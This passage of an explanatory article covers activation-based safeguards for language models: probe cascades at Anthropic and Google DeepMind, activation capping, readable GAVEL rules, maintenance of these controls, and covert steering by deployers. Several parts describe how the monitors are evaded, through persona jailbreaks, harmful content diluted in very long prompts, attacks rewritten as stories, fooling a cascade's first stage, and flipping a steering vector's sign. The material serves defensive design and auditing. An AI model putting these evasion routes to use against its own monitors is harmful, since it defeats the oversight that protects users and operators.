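The final system therefore uses about one-fortieth of the compute of the exchange classifier. Anthropic puts this at roughly 1% of the compute for Claude Opus 4. The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment, in which a system scores live traffic without acting on it, from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe forwarded about 5.5% of that traffic. Cunningham and colleagues' abstract in the proceedings of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, gives the same figures as the full paper. But an abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* on the conference's website gives a 5.4-fold reduction in compute and a 0.036% refusal rate, which are the results for the two-classifier cascade in the third row.

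The saving in compute is the clearest result. Anthropic measures its 87% drop in the refusal rate from the original 0.38%, but the rebuilt version of the earlier design already had a rate of only 0.073%, and the probe system refused slightly more than the cascade it replaced. The evidence that the probe system resists attacks better is weak because it rests on the discovery of only one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. If the system were no better than the earlier design, that many independent attempts would still find one vulnerability or none about 12% of the time. No tester found one method that got the system to answer all eight questions at that level of detail. However, experts working outside the bounty programme did eventually find such universal methods against the cascade without the probe, using automated tools and substantial effort.

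The shop's developer would also face a difficulty in training the probe, which has to score every token even though each training label covers a whole exchange. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless question and only one turns harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% score on the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues gave more weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, so that a harmless opening hardly counted. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token couldn't trigger an alarm. Each change reduced successful attacks on a fixed test set, and the two together worked better than either alone. Reading every layer instead of a few also reduced successful attacks.

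### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyber attacks in prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their simplest probe, which averaged its scores over all tokens, failed almost completely on very long prompts.

Averaging a probe's scores across all tokens can hide harmful content in a long prompt. Suppose the probe scores harmful tokens at 5 and ordinary ones at −1. If 50 of a prompt's 100 tokens are harmful, the average is 2. If the prompt has 100,000 tokens and the same 50 are harmful, the average is −0.997, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. The long prompts in the ordinary test traffic averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

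The remedy was to score every run of ten neighbouring tokens and keep the highest score, so that irrelevant text elsewhere can't dilute it. But a longer prompt has more runs that might score highly by chance, so the method of combining scores must also limit false alarms. The table compares several classifiers, including Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to look for attacks.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Rewritten attacks missed |
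|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 11.4% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 16.8% | 14.2% |
| Selected probe, highest ten-token run | 3.0% | 1.2% | 6.7% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 14.1% | 20.7% |

The selected probe learned only from short prompts. Training a probe directly on long ones also worked, but it took 22 times the resources. The selected probe missed more than two-fifths of the attacks in the last column, which another Gemini model had rewritten as part of a story. It missed so many partly because the researchers set its threshold to count a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. They also say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

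The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model classifier. Kramár and colleagues also combined it with Flash. They used the probe's result when its score was very high or very low and sent the rest to Flash. This combination made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. Google DeepMind has since used these findings to deploy probes in public versions of Gemini. The figures in the table come from test sets, not from that deployment.

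Both companies' systems read activations to determine whether to apply a block or some other measure. They don't steer the activations away from a concept, so their success isn't evidence that steering works as a control.

### What a cascade costs and what it misses

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study, calculate the average cost of a cascade as:

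cost = c₁ + f × c₂

Here c₁ is the compute the first stage uses, c₂ is the compute the second stage uses, and f is the share of traffic that the first stage passes on. If a probe uses 0.1% of the model's compute and passes 5% of traffic to a classifier that uses 20%, the average is 0.1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.1% of the model's compute. Running the classifier on all traffic would use 20%.

The second stage accounts for nearly all of the 1.1%, so a probe that used less compute would hardly lower the average. Making the probe more selective would help, since passing on 2.5% of traffic instead of 5% would lower the average to 0.6%. If the probe passed on 20%, the average would rise to 4.1%. This could happen after a change in traffic or if someone deliberately sent suspicious messages. The 0.1% figure for the probe is only illustrative, even in the original study, because the true figure depends on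 confidential details of the model.

In that study, a probe did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size. Retraining only the model's last layer as a classifier did slightly better than a separate classifier that uses about 25% of the model's compute. Using either as a first stage cut the whole system's compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of accuracy. But the attacks in the test set came from people trying to beat other safeguards. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also warn that an attacker who fools the weak first stage never reaches the strong second one.

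How the stages are combined matters as much as how good each one is. Suppose a probe and a classifier each catch 90% of legal opinions and wrongly flag 1% of other replies, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Legal opinions caught | Other replies blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Block if either flags the reply | 99% | 1.99% |
| Block only if both flag it | 81% | 0.01% |
| Same, with a more sensitive probe that catches 99% and flags 5% | 89.1% | 0.05% |

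A simple cascade follows the second rule, because the classifier checks only what the probe passes on. The first stage should be sensitive, as the third row shows. There, a more sensitive probe sends many more harmless replies to the classifier, but the classifier releases nearly all of them.

Detectors' mistakes are rarely independent, because a phrase that misleads one detector may also mislead another trained on the same examples. On Anthropic's test attacks, the probe's scores agreed less closely with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe's scores with a classifier's also stopped more attacks than averaging the two classifiers' scores. The shop would probably gain more by adding a probe to its output filter than by adding a second filter.

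### Activation capping as a candidate safeguard

Researchers have mostly tested steering as a safeguard in experiments on open models. Activation capping, which raises an activation's reading along the assistant direction to a set minimum, is among the more practical versions because it doesn't affect most ordinary replies. *The Assistant Axis* set the minimum at the 25th percentile of readings from 912,000 responses, some from the default assistant and some in other roles. Capping layers 46 to 53 of Qwen 3 32B, or 56 to 71 of Llama 3.3 70B, cut harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence did not fall overall.

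That is a good result for such a simple operation, but many jailbreaks would still work. Without capping, they succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% cut would leave a success rate of about 26% to 35%. The researchers also chose the layers and the minimum by comparing results on the same kinds of test, which probably makes the final figures look better than they should. They describe turning the method into a production system as an open challenge.

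One of the first problems to solve is that a control calibrated in English may not suit other languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, estimated the assistant direction separately in 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. Its cosine similarity to the English direction ranged from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili, compared with 0.969 between two separate English estimates. They also found that the model's normal state was above the minimum set on English data only in English. A cap using that minimum, though meant to leave ordinary replies unchanged, would therefore alter the model's normal state in the other 30 languages, most of all in those with the least text on the web.

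Yoo and colleagues measured the activations without running the cap, so its effect on replies is unknown. The effect might even be useful, since models tend to be less safe in those languages. But the shop should estimate and test any direction in each language its customers use, because a control that seems harmless in English could be constantly active in another language.

### Rules that people can read

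A probe for legal advice gives one score, and neither the shop's lawyer nor a regulator can tell from its weights what it counts as advice. In *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026), a small network detects 23 "cognitive elements" in the activations, such as creating content, making a threat or discussing personal information, and people write rules that combine them. The phishing rule, for example, applies when the model is creating content that asks someone to click something, hand something over or give personal information.

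The shop's rule could block only replies that predict an outcome, discuss a legal dispute and address the customer's own case. An explanation of the warranty might discuss a legal dispute without meeting the other two conditions. If the rule blocked a reply wrongly, the log would show which condition caused the error, and the shop could change the rule without retraining anything.

Rozenfeld and colleagues trained the GAVEL detector by having the model revise about 300 short texts per element while thinking about that element. They tested it on nine kinds of misuse and on harmless conversations about closely related subjects, and the false alarm rate was between 0% and 2%. Monitoring slowed Mistral-7B by less than 1%. GAVEL still caught more than 85% of harmful conversations in every category when they were diluted with harmless chatter, while GPT-4 acting as a judge caught only 12% of the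 diluted conversations that encouraged delusions.

GAVEL did less well on ordinary conversations, flagging 0.8% of dialogues from one public collection but 8.8% from another, UltraChat. At the higher rate, the shop would wrongly block 880 of 10,000 harmless conversations. The rate is possibly this high because the rules usually apply to the whole conversation, so elements from unrelated messages can combine to trigger a rule. A shorter window might help, but it could miss misuse that develops slowly.

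The detector learned from English texts and worked almost as well in Spanish and Mandarin. Both languages have plenty of training text, so these results don't show how well it would work in a language with less, such as Swahili. A rule can also trigger steering instead of a block, but the experiments measured only detection and didn't include attackers who try to avoid triggering the elements. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (July 2026) described GAVEL as still a research project.

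### Keeping a control working

A model update can break any control that depends on activations, even if the new model writes much the same text. Training can move a concept to a different direction, and the old vector would then change something else. The shop's developer should therefore keep the labelled examples and use them to recompute the vectors, probes and thresholds for each model. GAVEL works this way, and uses the same texts and rules on four different models. The updated control can then run in shadow for a few weeks, as Anthropic's did, before it starts blocking replies.

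Vectors and dictionaries need protection because they are useful to an adversary. *Steering the CensorShip* (2025) makes a model censor more by adding a multiple of a vector, and less by subtracting it. Changing a sign in a settings file could therefore reverse a safeguard. Someone with copies of a probe and the model could also search privately for inputs the probe misses before trying them on the live service. *Memory Inception* (2026), which steers models through the stored results of earlier computation, recommends access control, audit logs and human review for sensitive steering material. For the shop, this could mean requiring a second person to approve any change to a vector, strength or threshold.

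Each log entry should record the versions of the model and the control, the probe's score, the threshold, what the software did and what the customer received. Without the versions, the shop may be unable to investigate a complaint about a reply from last month, because the same model can behave differently after a change to the software around it. The logs will also contain customers' messages, so the shop needs limits on who can read them and how long it keeps them.

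The developer must also decide in advance what happens if part of the control fails. The 1975 design rules that include least privilege also include fail-safe defaults, which means refusing access unless something explicitly permits it. If the second stage of Anthropic's cascade failed and the system applied this rule literally, blocking everything the probe had passed to that stage, refusals would rise from 0.05% to about 5.5% of traffic. Letting those exchanges through would be worse, because they are the most suspicious ones. The shop could instead send such conversations to its staff or answer from a list of approved replies until the classifier is back.

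Silent failures are more dangerous than crashes because they can go unnoticed. If a software update stops loading the steering vector, for example, the model still writes fluent replies. The developer can catch this by sending the live system two fixed messages every few minutes, one asking for a legal opinion and one asking about a refund. An alarm should go off if the system answers the first or blocks the second.

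### When the deployer is the one to worry about

Whoever runs a model can also misuse these controls to hide subjects from its users. Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that least-privilege controls could serve opaque censorship, discriminatory access tiers or selective suppression of information. Steering is especially easy to hide because it adds nothing to the prompt that a user might extract.

*The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) proves that outsiders can't tell from a model's replies alone whether a preference comes from training or from the provider adjusting the token scores. Suppose a model would recommend brands A and B equally often, and the provider adjusts the token scores so that it recommends A 80% of the time. Another provider could train a model that recommends A 80% of the time with no adjustment. Both services would produce the same replies with the same probabilities,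 so outsiders couldn't tell them apart however many questions they asked. The proof is about token scores, but the same is true of steering with a fixed vector. Adding the same vector to every activation at a layer is equivalent to adding constants to that layer's output, which a developer could store in the weights.

Camargo argues that auditors should examine the whole running system and not just the model, but presents no evidence that major providers secretly steer their models towards political or commercial ends. The main proposal is attestation, in which secure hardware signs a statement of exactly which weights, steering settings, sampling rules and software are running. A tamper-evident log would record every change, and authorised auditors could check the declared settings without the provider having to publish them. Attestation can show that a service runs its declared policy,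 but people still have to judge whether that policy is acceptable.

Tests from outside can help find bias, even if they can't locate its source. An auditor with a reference copy of the model can send the same questions to the copy and the service, then look for subjects on which their answers differ. Without a copy, the auditor can repeatedly ask the service to compare two brands, swapping their order, and check whether it keeps picking the same one.

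Political censorship is harder to test for, because a model may refuse the same question for safety reasons. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) wrote 3,600 politically sensitive prompts, then replaced each with a neutral question asking whether the model could discuss the topic. They count a refusal of the neutral question as censorship. By this measure, Llama 3.1 8B censored 26.7% of topics and Llama 3.3 70B censored 0.9%. But the 26.7% figure excludes the 87% of the smaller model's replies to the neutral questions that were irrelevant or nonsensical. Outright refusals made up 3.5% of all its replies to those questions. Clumsy safety training, with no political motive, could also cause a model to refuse a neutral question.

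They also used LEACE to erase the concept of politics, fitting it on 150 political and 150 other prompts. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on the original prompts fell from 63% to 15%, which suggests that the political content had caused many of the refusals. The same operation made Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, fail on every prompt. A deployer who erases a subject could therefore also disable a safeguard, intentionally or not.

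Rauba and colleagues ask deployers to pair such controls with transparency, monitoring and adversarial testing, and to check how the controls affect different groups of users. The shop can easily be transparent by stating on the chat page that the assistant doesn't give opinions on legal disputes, and by having the assistant repeat this when the subject comes up. Otherwise, the customer with the broken sofa might ask about going to court, get a friendly answer that covers only refunds, and conclude that they have no case.
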